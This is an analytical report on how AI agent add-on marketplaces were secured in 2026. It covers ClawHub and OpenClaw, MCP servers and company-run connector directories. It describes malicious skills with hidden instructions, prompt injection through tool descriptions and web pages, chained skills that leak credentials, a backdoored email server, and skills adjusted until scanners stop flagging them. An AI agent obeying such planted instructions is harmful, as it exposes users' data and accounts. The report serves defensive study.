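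Google's language model Gemini then read SKILL.md and any scripts it referred to. It summarised what the skill would do, such as downloading and running outside code, accessing sensitive data or pushing the agent into unsafe behaviour. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill daily.

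Skills could be published before the scan reached a verdict, so the scan belongs at level 2 of the eight-level scale of control. It could block downloads as well as attach warnings. But an attacker whose skill was labeled suspicious rather than malicious could still reach anyone who ignored the warning.

Daily rescanning can catch malware that VirusTotal did not recognise at first. It is much less effective against scripts or web pages that a skill fetches after installation, because they are not in the scanned archive. OpenClaw conceded that scanning would not catch everything and told users that a clean result did not make a skill safe.

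### More skills than anyone looked at

Koi kept scanning, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills, some posing as security scanners. The registry was growing even faster than the number of malicious skills. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) measured its size on three later dates, reconstructing the March figure from partial records.

| Date in 2026 | Skills listed | Source |
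|---|---|---|
| 1–2 February | 2,857 | Koi |
| 16 February | more than 10,700 | Koi |
| 20 March | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| 22 June | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
| 14 July | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |

New listings peaked in March, and 26,229 of that month's listings were still visible in June. The registry grew by about 349 skills a day between the March and June counts, and by about 133 a day from the June count to mid-July.

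Users gave very little public feedback on these skills. In June, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comments. The median skill had 515 downloads, but a download does not show that anyone read the instructions. Popularity could also mislead users, because Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that let any attacker move a skill to the top of ClawHub's rankings.

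Outside researchers also lost some ways of checking the registry. Between March and June, ClawHub's public repository of skill files became inaccessible and the site stopped showing the text of comments. In June, OpenClaw released the scan results for 67,453 skills. Researchers can use these to compare scanners, but they need to read the skills to find out which scanner is right.

Human review was more practical than the size of ClawHub's catalogue suggests. Of the skills listed on 14 July, 63,574 had also been listed in June and about 4,500 were new, or roughly 206 new skills a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 34 hours of work a day, which five reviewers could have done. In 2009, Apple's 40 reviewers handled about six times as many submissions a day.

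Updates would have taken reviewers more time than new skills. OpenClaw reported in June that it was scanning thousands of newly published versions every day. At ten minutes each, even 2,000 would take 333 hours, or about 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. New skills had also been arriving at least four times as fast in March, when the registry most needed reviewers. A well-funded registry could have paid people to read the first version of every skill, but attackers would then have had more reason to hide malware in an update.

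### Campaigns that passed the scanners

Tencent published a scan of more than 50,000 ClawHub skills on 24 April. *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports both familiar malware and a newer kind of attack that uses a skill's ordinary functions.

The five unblocked skills that Unit 42 found between February and May used a mix of old and new methods. Two of them, published on 17 May for users of the charting service TradingView, installed password-stealing software on Macs. They used the same kind of lure as more than 300 of the ClawHavoc skills, yet ClawHub's audit passed one and had no verdict on the other. A third hid known malware in a file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had disclosed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

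The other two skills made money in less familiar ways. One posed as a financial adviser and steered users towards about 60 products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch. Outside buyers might then mistake the agents' activity for real demand, so people who had never installed the skill could also lose money.

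Unit 42 reported all five skills to ClawHub, which deleted them and banned their publishers. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the findings on 25 June. Unit 42 did not say how many people had lost money or passwords, so the number of skills is a poor measure of the harm. Removing the skills did not shut down the attackers' equipment, and a server from the February campaign was still active more than three months after researchers first exposed it.

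In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that Zenity Labs had found attackers who cloned AI skills and only later added code that stole credentials. This is the same method used with the browser extensions that turned malicious after years of ordinary use. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims may be lower, because some people may have downloaded a clean version and others may have downloaded several times.

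Another campaign used a fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub to spread password-stealing malware, as Help Net Security reported. By October, attackers were also trying to deceive the people and programs that check skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills submitted to the service.

### ClawScan and the wait before publication

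ClawHub's developers knew that antivirus checks were poorly suited to instructions in plain English. They first added an AI agent that looked for risks specific to other agents, and on 1 June they announced a larger system built with the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to OpenClaw, each new version of a skill now goes through three scanners. They are VirusTotal, ClawHub's own scanner for dangerous code patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and what it does.

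An AI agent called ClawScan then weighs the three results together with the skill's origin and moderation history, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings are advisory, so they cannot block a skill by themselves. ClawHub also publishes a Skill Card for each skill, which lists its publisher, source and abilities, along with ClawScan's findings. ClawHub verifies these details instead of copying the author's description.

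Of the 67,453 skills in the June data, ClawScan rated 206 malicious and 25,504 (38%) suspicious. OpenClaw had a good reason not to block suspicious skills, since that would have removed so much of the catalogue, but a warning that appears on so many skills is easy to ignore.

By July, ClawHub had replaced this with more specific labels. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* separates the audit result ("Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious") from a risk level that shows how much power a skill has. A legitimate skill that posts to a user's account might get "Review" and medium risk. This is an improvement because users can tell a powerful skill from one that looks deceptive. Only the "Malicious" result comes with clear advice not to install the skill.

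It is harder to tell when skills first had to wait for these checks. OpenClaw's June announcement described a check that every skill passed before publication. But on 11 June its instructions to authors, *Publishing*, said only that new releases "may" stay out of normal installation and download until review finished, and the wording was the same on 8 July.

By 25 November, ClawHub kept each new release out of search, installation and download until the security checks passed, according to that day's version of OpenClaw's *Publishing*. It did not publish a release if the checks found malicious content, failed repeatedly or timed out. The guide does not list a suspicious rating among the reasons for refusal, so skills with that rating presumably still appeared with a warning.

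This is mandatory vetting, level 3 of the scale. If the June announcement was accurate, ClawHub reached it about four months after the first known malicious uploads. If "may" allowed for real exceptions, ClawHub reached it between 8 July and 25 November, up to 302 days after those uploads. The later range is safer to use, because authors and users could not tell which releases would wait. In May, a malicious skill that Unit 42 discovered was available without a verdict, so the rule was not yet working then.

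### Rules for publishers and names

A scanner checks one release at a time, but the account with 314 malicious skills would have stood out for its volume alone. OpenClaw now forbids authors from publishing large numbers of low-effort listings or flooding the search results with near-identical skills. Signed-in users can report a skill for deception, suspicious installation steps or impersonation. After a severe finding, moderators can hide a publisher's existing skills and hide new ones by default.

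By November, ClawHub was checking publishers daily for signs of abuse. It automatically warns any account that exceeds a set threshold. If the account is still over the threshold at the next check after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against it automatically. Weaker signals do not trigger automatic action. The warning gives a careless author time to fix problems, but it would also give a malicious one more time to do harm. ClawHub therefore still depends on its scanners and moderation holds to stop malware quickly.

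Attackers could also use names to gain trust. Besides skills, ClawHub distributes plugins, packages that extend OpenClaw and often contain code. Some have names such as @openclaw/security-gate, whose first part, the scope, is supposed to identify the publisher. By 11 June, ClawHub's instructions already required the scope to match the account that published the plugin.

ClawHub had not enforced this for every plugin. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Manifold Security had found 23 plugins under the @openclaw and @clawhub scopes that belonged to unrelated accounts. Of the 1,508 plugins, 557 had a scope. Manifold reviewed the 23 by hand and found no malicious code, though attackers could have exploited the gap.

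Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and added a process for name disputes, according to HEAL Security. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* notes that ClawHub had not reserved the official scopes for every package already published. Chrome's ban on remote code similarly applied to new extensions long before it applied to old ones.

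By November, ClawHub also rejected skill labels such as "official", "verified", "trusted" and "staff-pick" when authors tried to add them as topics, including versions with different capitals or spacing.

### What remained optional in November 2026

The changes that took days had almost no effect on honest authors. The reporting feature and background scan didn't delay releases, and withdrawing 23 plugins affected only a handful of accounts. Making every release wait for checks was a bigger step, because a scanner that failed or timed out would now block a legitimate release. ClawHub gives automated plugin releases 30 minutes by default to pass the checks and become public, while npm's scan usually takes about five minutes. The burden on honest authors probably explains much of the delay in requiring checks, though ClawHub could have held back new accounts' skills much earlier without affecting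 established authors.

ClawHub quickly added stronger publishing credentials but did not make them mandatory. Between 11 June and 8 July, OpenClaw's *Publishing* gained instructions for trusted publishing, which lets a build system release a package without a stored token. On ClawHub, it covers plugins but not skills, and a plugin's first release still requires an ordinary login or token. In November, some common types of automated plugin release still required a stored token, the kind of credential that attackers had stolen on npm.

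By 25 November, OpenClaw had announced that AIG, the tool behind Tencent's April scan, was being added to ClawScan to check every uploaded skill and plugin. OpenClaw also released its scanning software for anyone to run, and OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) dates the released version to 17 July. Companies can use it to test skills from any source before their staff install them. Attackers can also run their own copy on a malicious skill and adjust the skill until it is no longer flagged.

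ClawHub had still not reached level 4 of the scale, publisher verification. The process for disputed names applies only when somebody claims a name. Users also did not have to get their skills from ClawHub, and a skill copied from another website can run without passing any of the registry's checks.

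## OpenClaw itself: exposed installations, flaws and default settings

Skills that bypass ClawHub still run inside OpenClaw, so the harm they can do depends on OpenClaw's protections. Within days of OpenClaw going viral, its developers removed the option to run it without a login, and they published hundreds of security notices in the months that followed. But the sandbox was still off by default in version 2.0, released in August 2026.

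### The gateway and what it controls

The gateway is the part of OpenClaw that runs continuously and connects everything else. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces a message through the system. An adapter for WhatsApp, Slack or another chat service checks whether the sender is allowed to give orders, then hands the message to the gateway. The gateway passes it to the agent runtime, which sends it to a language model along with the earlier conversation and any loaded skills. If the model asks to run a command, the gateway forwards the request to a process on the user's machine, which checks the command against a list of permitted commands before running it.

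*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gateway also handles logins and the pairing of new devices. Anyone who controls it can therefore use whatever the agent can use. On 25 January 2026 a researcher found hundreds of gateway control panels open to the internet. According to MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, the researcher could read credentials for connected applications in OpenClaw's configuration file, and gained full control of the container OpenClaw ran in by typing requests into the chat window.

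Moving a password out of the configuration file doesn't help much when the agent can search the rest of the machine. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, João Cruz of the security company Bitsight describes asking his own installation for its configuration file, which did not contain his Anthropic key. He then asked for the key itself, and the agent ran a series of commands until it found it.

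### Which protections were on

Even in January, OpenClaw by default accepted connections only from the machine it ran on. But many people wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented cheap servers and opened the gateway to the internet. Cruz found that OpenClaw had some safeguards against this, including a block on insecure outside connections, but that users could switch off some of them with one setting. Other users put a relay program in front of the gateway, which made every visitor look like a local user.

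Before the project was renamed OpenClaw, users could also run the gateway with no login. The first release under the new name, around 30 January, removed that option but still accepted the single letter "a" as a password. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, its ready-made container images are an exception to the local-only default and accept outside connections unless the user changes the setting. OpenClaw also lists a gateway open to other machines without a login among the problems its settings audit command looks for, so such installations evidently still occur.

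The developers have been much less willing to restrict what the agent does once someone is logged in. OpenClaw calls its default of running commands without asking "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Its threat model labels the sandbox as the default, and a copy of its security policy may explain why. According to OpenClaw, one setting preferred the sandbox for running commands, but a second left the sandbox off, so commands ran on the host anyway. Version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code and left that off too, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises a report in The Register. Version 2.0 also added a store for passwords and keys, but did not encrypt them on disk.

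Prompt injection lets strangers give instructions to an OpenClaw agent. This weakens the argument in OpenClaw's defence, which is that each installation serves one trusted owner who wants an assistant that works without interruption. That argument would be good if all the agent's instructions came from the owner. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenClaw's built-in defences stopped only 17% of 47 attacks. Users have to turn on the sandbox themselves, and those who most need it are the least likely to know this.

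### CVE-2026-25253 and the flaws that followed

The best-known flaw in OpenClaw is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A malicious link could make OpenClaw send an attacker the token that controls its gateway, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). The attacker could then turn off safety controls and run commands. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that installations that accepted only local connections were also vulnerable, because the victim's own browser made the connection.

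The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, at the end of January. Hive Pro's *One Click to Compromise* dates the first disclosure to 26 January, Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package, versions &lt;2026.1.29-beta.1* (2026) dates it to 30 January, and the University of Toronto dates the public announcement to 3 February. Even counting from 26 January, the fix took only three or four days. By 3 February the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded that demonstration code existed and that a successful attack would give total control, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

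OpenClaw had no central way to update every installation, according to a VentureBeat article reposted by Claw Times, so even a quick fix protected only the owners who installed it. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported that the security company SecurityScorecard had counted 40,214 exposed installations. An attacker could completely take over 12,812 of these, or about 32%, many of them running old versions. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations grow after the project had become OpenClaw, which means that people were still installing a version that could run without a login. These figures cover only installations visible from the internet, and nobody could count the private ones that still had the flaw.

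Later flaws often involved a permission check that OpenClaw made in one place and missed in another. Until version 2026.2.2, the gateway could skip its check of a device's identity, a flaw GitLab rates 8.1 out of 10 for severity. OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* records that cancelled login tokens kept working until version 2026.4.15. A third flaw let a WhatsApp group's identifier pass as a trusted sender's. NixOS lists it as present from version 2026.3.22 until 2026.6.6, so the developers introduced it after the first wave of security work. In late September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) reported another missing check in the Slack connection.

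Suwansathit and colleagues attribute this pattern to OpenClaw's design, in which each component applies its own trust rules. Fixing one component therefore doesn't protect the others, and an attacker may be able to combine several modest flaws into a serious one.

### How many installations were exposed

Several companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw, usually by trying port 18789, the gateway's usual network port. Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for web pages with the control panel's title. Bitsight scanned daily for almost two weeks and counted the distinct installations it found across all its scans. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported SecurityScorecard's first count, and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compared a later SecurityScorecard count with its own search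 of Censys's data.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with the control panel's title | Censys |
| 27 January–8 February | more than 30,000 | Distinct installations over 13 daily scans | Cruz |
| February, first report | 40,214 | Installations at 28,663 internet addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February, peak | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's highest count | CyberDesserts |
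| Late March | almost 500,000 | A live Censys search during an interview | Claw Times |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Installations that Censys had just confirmed | CyberDesserts |

The last two figures come from the same search engine at nearly the same time, but one is about eight times the other. CyberDesserts published its query, which covered four ports and only installations that had answered since 30 March. Etay Maor of Cato Networks, who ran the other search during the interview, said the total had been 230,000 a week earlier. The article does not include his query, and a broader one could have counted old records or unrelated software. Research papers have nevertheless repeated the larger number, including *ASTELD* (2026), which adds that more than 15,000 of the installations were directly exploitable.

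Counts also differ because one machine can appear several times. SecurityScorecard's first report had 1.4 installations per address. A total built up over many days also includes servers their owners have since shut down. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list of 250,586 installations with an activity status for each, so its total may include some that are no longer running. Some apparent installations may be honeypots, decoys researchers set up to watch attackers. One team Cruz quotes put a honeypot on OpenClaw's port and saw the first probes within minutes.

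"Exposed" usually means only that a stranger can reach the login page. Censys found that most of the installations it saw still required a token. But an installation behind a relay service may be reachable without appearing in any scan. A widely shared map said to show OpenClaw installations actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

Exposure may well have peaked between 31 January and 31 March, but the published figures cannot establish how much it then fell. CyberDesserts concludes that it fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, but this compares SecurityScorecard's count with one from Censys. The two counts from Censys's data show an almost threefold rise from 31 January to 31 March, although they too used different queries. CyberDesserts' warning that an owner who closes the port disappears from the count without changing what the agent can do is better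 supported.

### Hundreds of advisories and an outside audit

OpenClaw's early security policy named a head of security, Jamieson O'Reilly, but offered no payment for reports. OpenClaw called the project "a labor of love" with no budget for such payments. Researchers sent reports anyway. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories (a project's notices describing flaws) up to 15 April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 up to 15 May. The final row below is the difference between the two totals.

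| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January–16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17–28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March–15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 April–15 May | 132 | 4.4 |

About half of the 470 concerned the gateway or the chat adapters, and only 28 concerned the distribution of plugins and skills. Better vetting at ClawHub would therefore not have addressed most of them.

The developers clearly put a lot of work into repairs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* matches 472 of the 602 advisories to the code changes that fixed them, and the rest may also have been fixed. Chen and colleagues recorded 11,539 security-related events on GitHub up to 18 March, though this counts activity, not completed repairs. By early May the developers had also tightened permission lists, moved functions out of the core program into plugins and added stricter automated tests, according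 to codepipelines' *OpenClaw Details Its Public Security Hardening* (2026). The pace of this work also contributed to trouble with two releases in late April, after which OpenClaw published a post titled "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week".

In September the project reported the results of an audit that the security firm Trail of Bits carried out as part of an OpenAI programme. The auditors confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The developers fixed all the flaws that needed action. Recurring problems included permissions getting lost between the steps of a long request, and running tasks that could keep access after their owner had withdrawn it.

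### Who pays for OpenClaw and who decides

When OpenClaw went viral, Peter Steinberger was paying for it himself and losing up to $10,000 a month, according to Fortune (2026). On 15 February, OpenAI announced that it was hiring him. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote on his website, steipete.me, that OpenAI was already sponsoring the project.

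The foundation, an American non-profit, was set up on 8 July, according to Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation*. That was almost five months after the announcement. It hired the project's first full-time team, including six engineers. More than 600 advisories had come out before then, so the project handled its busiest period with volunteers and whatever help its sponsors provided.

The University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor and OpenAI is another major one. Donations from others make the project less dependent on OpenAI's money. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers, some of whom work on security, and Red Hat also contributes staff. The foundation describes itself as neutral ground for every AI company. But OpenClaw says "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", and Peter, the project's founder, leads a team at OpenAI that works on improving the product.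 Whether to turn on the sandbox by default is a technical decision, so an OpenAI employee presumably still makes it.

### Worse software or more searching

The February surge in published flaws almost certainly happened because more people were looking for them, not because the developers were writing worse code. Advisories nearly tripled from one fortnight to the next, and the program can't have become three times worse in that time. OpenClaw attributes the flood of reports partly to its timing. In January, the maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, had ended their reward scheme after receiving too many technical-sounding reports with nothing exploitable in them. But unusable reports alone can't explain the advisories, since hundreds of the advisories led to identifiable repairs.

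The spring figures are harder to interpret because a steady four or five advisories a day may mean that researchers were still working through old mistakes, or that developers were adding new ones as quickly as others removed them. The WhatsApp flaw shows that some of the mistakes were new. Maintainers told GitHub that many accepted first-time contributions came from non-developers who had used agents to write the code. That could plausibly introduce more flaws, but nobody has shown that it did.

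The total also depends on what counts as a flaw. OpenClaw rejects reports that rely on prompt injection alone, and its early policy excluded installations that users had exposed to the internet. The advisories therefore omit two of the main ways an owner might be harmed.

Knowing when each flaw was introduced would help separate the two explanations. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* collected the faulty code behind 446 advisories, and researchers could search the project's history for the date each mistake first appeared. If most were already there in January, the later advisories mainly reflect people searching for existing flaws. If the number of new mistakes per thousand changed lines is rising, the software is getting worse.

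Two independent audits of the same version would give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, including 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If the second team found the same share of all flaws, the total is 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the flaws that are easy to find. Repeating the audits each year with the same hours of work would show whether the total was falling, which a count of advisories cannot show.

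## Tool servers and company-run agent directories

OpenClaw's maintainers can tighten its defaults, but agents also act through outside services such as mail and databases. Many agents reach these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Anyone could write and distribute an MCP server without prior review, whereas OpenAI had required review for ChatGPT plugins in 2023. MCP's maintainers still leave review to others, but OpenAI and Anthropic now check MCP servers before listing them in their own directories.

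### How MCP connects agents to tools

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connecting ten AI applications to twenty services could take up to 200 separate integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and service has to support it only once, for a total of 30 implementations. Li and colleagues describe the need for so many separate integrations as the problem MCP was meant to solve. By December 2025, MCP had 10,000 active servers and its software kits had 97 million monthly downloads, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2025). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads had passed 400 million by July 2026. Many downloads are probably automatic, so they are better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

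An MCP server offers an agent tools, such as one that sends an email, and supplies a description of each tool and a list of the inputs it accepts. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool. This separates data from instructions better than a skill does, but only partly, because the model still reads whatever the server's author wrote. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a malicious tool description changed how an agent used a trusted tool from another server.

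A local server runs on the user's machine and may have the same access to files as the user. A remote server runs on its developer's computers, so it can reach only what the agent sends it and the accounts the user connects. But the developer can change it at any time without the user installing anything.

### Access rules and the first malicious server

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) first worked on controlling access to accounts. In March 2025 they added an authorization framework based on OAuth, a system that lets a user give a program limited access to an account through a token instead of a password. In June they required agents to state which server a token was for, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens meant for others. From November, servers could ask for permissions in stages instead of all at once. In July 2026 the maintainers required agents to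 keep each login service's credentials separate.

These rules limit what a stolen or misdirected token can do, but they can't show whether a server is malicious. The first malicious MCP server found in real use, postmark-mcp, would have complied with all of them, because users had authorised it to send their email. It was an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark email service. Koi found that its author had copied Postmark's own code and published 15 versions that worked properly. The next version, released on 17 September 2025 according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line of code that sent the author a blind copy of every email.

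Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Koi admits this is a guess, and one organisation can account for many downloads. The author deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed kept working.

### A registry that leaves the checking to others

MCP's maintainers had opened a preview of an official registry nine days before the malicious version appeared. The registry stores descriptions of servers and links to them, while the code stays on npm, PyPI or the developer's own computers. Each server's name includes a GitHub account or web domain, and publishers must prove they control it before they can list the server. The publisher of postmark-mcp could therefore have listed it only under a name containing their own account or domain, which might have warned a careful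 user.

The registry does not scan code. Its maintainers remove malware and spam when they learn of them, but they leave servers with known security flaws in place. In their moderation policy, they tell anyone using the listings to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry has level 1 of the eight-level scale of control (removal after reports) and a weak form of level 4 (publisher verification).

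The maintainers' defence is that the registry exists to supply other marketplaces, which can set stricter rules for their own users. That division of labour is sensible if people get their servers from those marketplaces, but Li and colleagues report that people typically install servers straight from code repositories, where the marketplaces' rules don't apply.

The maintainers also rely on npm and other package registries to scan code. Since July 2026, npm has scanned packages before anyone can install them, so MCP servers distributed there now undergo mandatory vetting (level 3), even though MCP's own rules haven't changed. Remote servers aren't covered because they have no package for npm to scan.

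Even the ownership check had a gap. For servers packaged as containers, the registry checked the container's label with the service that stored it. If that service returned a "too many requests" error, the registry skipped the check and accepted the listing, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail*. A publisher could use this to attach their own name to someone else's software, but not to publish under someone else's name, so the direct harm was probably small. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.7.9. ClawHub's November rules handle the same situation more safely because a release stays unpublished if its checks keep failing.

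In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. This made MCP less dependent on one company, but it added no new checks, and the same maintainers kept making the technical decisions. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026), published in August, lists five priorities, which include security for agents' identities but not vetting servers. The next version of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027, but the maintainers could tighten the registry's rules before then.

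### Why ChatGPT plugins failed

ChatGPT plugins had safeguards besides their mandatory review. They ran on their developers' servers and could perform only the operations those developers had declared. Users also turned them on for one conversation at a time.

OpenAI closed the plugin store after about a year and directed developers to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people could set up in plain language and share in its GPT Store. Li and colleagues attribute the low adoption of plugins to the programming skills needed to write them and to their inability to carry out complicated, multi-step procedures. The closure may therefore not be evidence that strict review drives developers away.

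OpenAI allowed outside add-ons again, with review in place. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced that submissions were open on 17 December, and VentureBeat reported that approved apps would be available to more than 800 million users. That audience gives developers a good reason to accept review. A small open project can't offer as large an audience, so it risks losing more developers if it imposes the same rules.

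### What OpenAI checks, and what it can't see

OpenAI now calls these add-ons plugins again. A plugin can contain skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both. One directory serves both ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every publisher to first verify their identity as a person or a business.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the next steps. The developer uploads the plugin, and OpenAI scans any skills in it. If the plugin uses a server, the developer proves control of its web domain and provides a test account and a video. The developer also writes eight test cases, five that the plugin should handle and three that it should refuse. The plugin appears in the directory only after OpenAI approves it and the developer publishes it. The directory therefore has mandatory vetting and publisher verification. It may not always have human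 review (level 5), because OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews".

OpenAI keeps checking plugins after they are published. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* gives the example of a note-taking plugin whose developer adds a tool for creating notes, changes the search tool and deletes the archive tool. The archive tool disappears at the next daily scan. The new tool becomes available only after it passes automated checks, and users keep the old description of the search tool until the new description passes.

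These checks cover the tools' descriptions, but OpenAI keeps no copy of the server's code. A developer could add a line like the one in postmark-mcp to a remote server without changing the description of its email tool. Google spent years getting Chrome extensions to keep all their logic inside the package that its store reviewed, whereas a remote server's logic is outside the review from the start. Remote servers at least don't run on the user's computer. Skills in a plugin are better protected because any change to them requires a new review.

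### Anthropic's two labels

At first, developers applied to Anthropic's Connectors Directory through a form, and Anthropic contacted those whose servers seemed a good fit. Anthropic now scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as "Community", a label for connectors it has not reviewed in depth. Software then selects the most useful connectors for closer review, in which staff test every tool. Those that pass get a "Verified" label. Mozilla made a similar change in 2017, when it let software approve most new Firefox extensions.

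Anthropic is inconsistent about what "Verified" means. Its overview of the directory says it reviews verified connectors for security, but its explanation of the labels says verification is not a security audit. The second account is more reliable because it describes what the staff do. Developers can also change their tools after the review. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026) describes a similar system for the company's coding agent, with automated screening for every plugin and a badge for those that pass human review.

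The Anthropic Software Directory Policy covers skills as well as connectors. It bans hidden instructions and instructions that the agent fetches from elsewhere. Both Anthropic and OpenAI ban advertising and tools that transfer money. Those rules would exclude the two ClawHub skills that Unit 42 found promoting products for commission and pooling agents' cryptocurrency, but only if someone noticed what the skills did.

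Users can still connect to servers outside the directories. In Claude, anyone with a server's web address can add it as a custom connector, which Anthropic does not review. OpenAI allows custom connections for private use. Neither company has been as strict as Apple, whose phones blocked unapproved apps from the start.

### Well-known skills that are unsafe together

Some companies, including NVIDIA, offer curated catalogues of skills. A known publisher is less likely to steal passwords but can still make mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contained any. Three analysts confirmed 53 weaknesses, which affected 23 repositories, or nearly a third, but at most about 3% of the skills. These repositories were popular rather than curated, so the rate in a carefully checked catalogue could be lower.

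Skills that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. In one of the paper's examples, a backup skill copies a user's passwords and keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public website. An attacker who gets the agent to read a malicious web page can make it run the backup skill and then the debugging skill. Gandhi and colleagues found two real combinations of this kind in the same repositories.

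*CompoSkill* built harmful sequences from marketplace skills that had each passed the marketplace's safety audit. The scanners it tested failed to block many of these sequences. A directory that approves listings one at a time can miss this danger, however careful its reviewers are, because the danger depends on what else the user has installed.

### Why fewer reports prove little

Most documented attacks on agent users through add-ons have involved open catalogues such as ClawHub and npm. Company-run directories may well be safer, but they are also much smaller. Anthropic's directory listed 369 connectors on 19 June 2026, according to DirJournal, while ClawHub listed about 65,000 skills that month.

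ClawScan had rated about 0.3% of those skills malicious. If Anthropic's directory had the same rate, we would expect about one malicious connector among the 369, with about a 33% chance of none (0.997^369). A clean record in a directory of that size is therefore weak evidence that review works. The publishers' identities are better evidence. DirJournal cites a count of 310 companies with official connectors, and an established company has more to lose from stealing its customers' data than an anonymous account does.

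Outsiders can also examine open catalogues more easily. Koi audited every skill on ClawHub in February, and it caught postmark-mcp because anyone could compare the new version with the old one. Running a tool on a remote server protects the user's computer, but it also makes a dishonest developer harder to catch because researchers have no code to compare. If postmark-mcp had run that way, they could have found the extra copies of emails only by sending test emails and inspecting what arrived, or by getting access to the server.

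A bad plugin in ChatGPT could affect far more people than most skills on ClawHub. OpenAI reduces this risk by promoting very few new plugins. Users have to search for the rest by name or follow a direct link.

### Leaving the open ecosystem

People worried about OpenClaw can switch to an agent that a company runs for them, such as OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse, instead of waiting for OpenClaw to improve. The company can fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas OpenClaw users have to install each update themselves. The company can also set the agent's permissions and remove bad add-ons from its directory. For people who would never turn on a sandbox, switching is probably the quickest way to get better protection.

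In return, the company decides what the agent may do. OpenAI does not approve plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connections to other companies' services, and it reserves the right to remove any plugin for any reason and without notice. A user who wants an agent to trade cryptocurrency, or to work with a service whose owner hasn't cooperated, has a reason to stay with OpenClaw. Switching also doesn't remove the risk of prompt injection. Anthropic warns its own users about that risk despite Claude's built-in protections.

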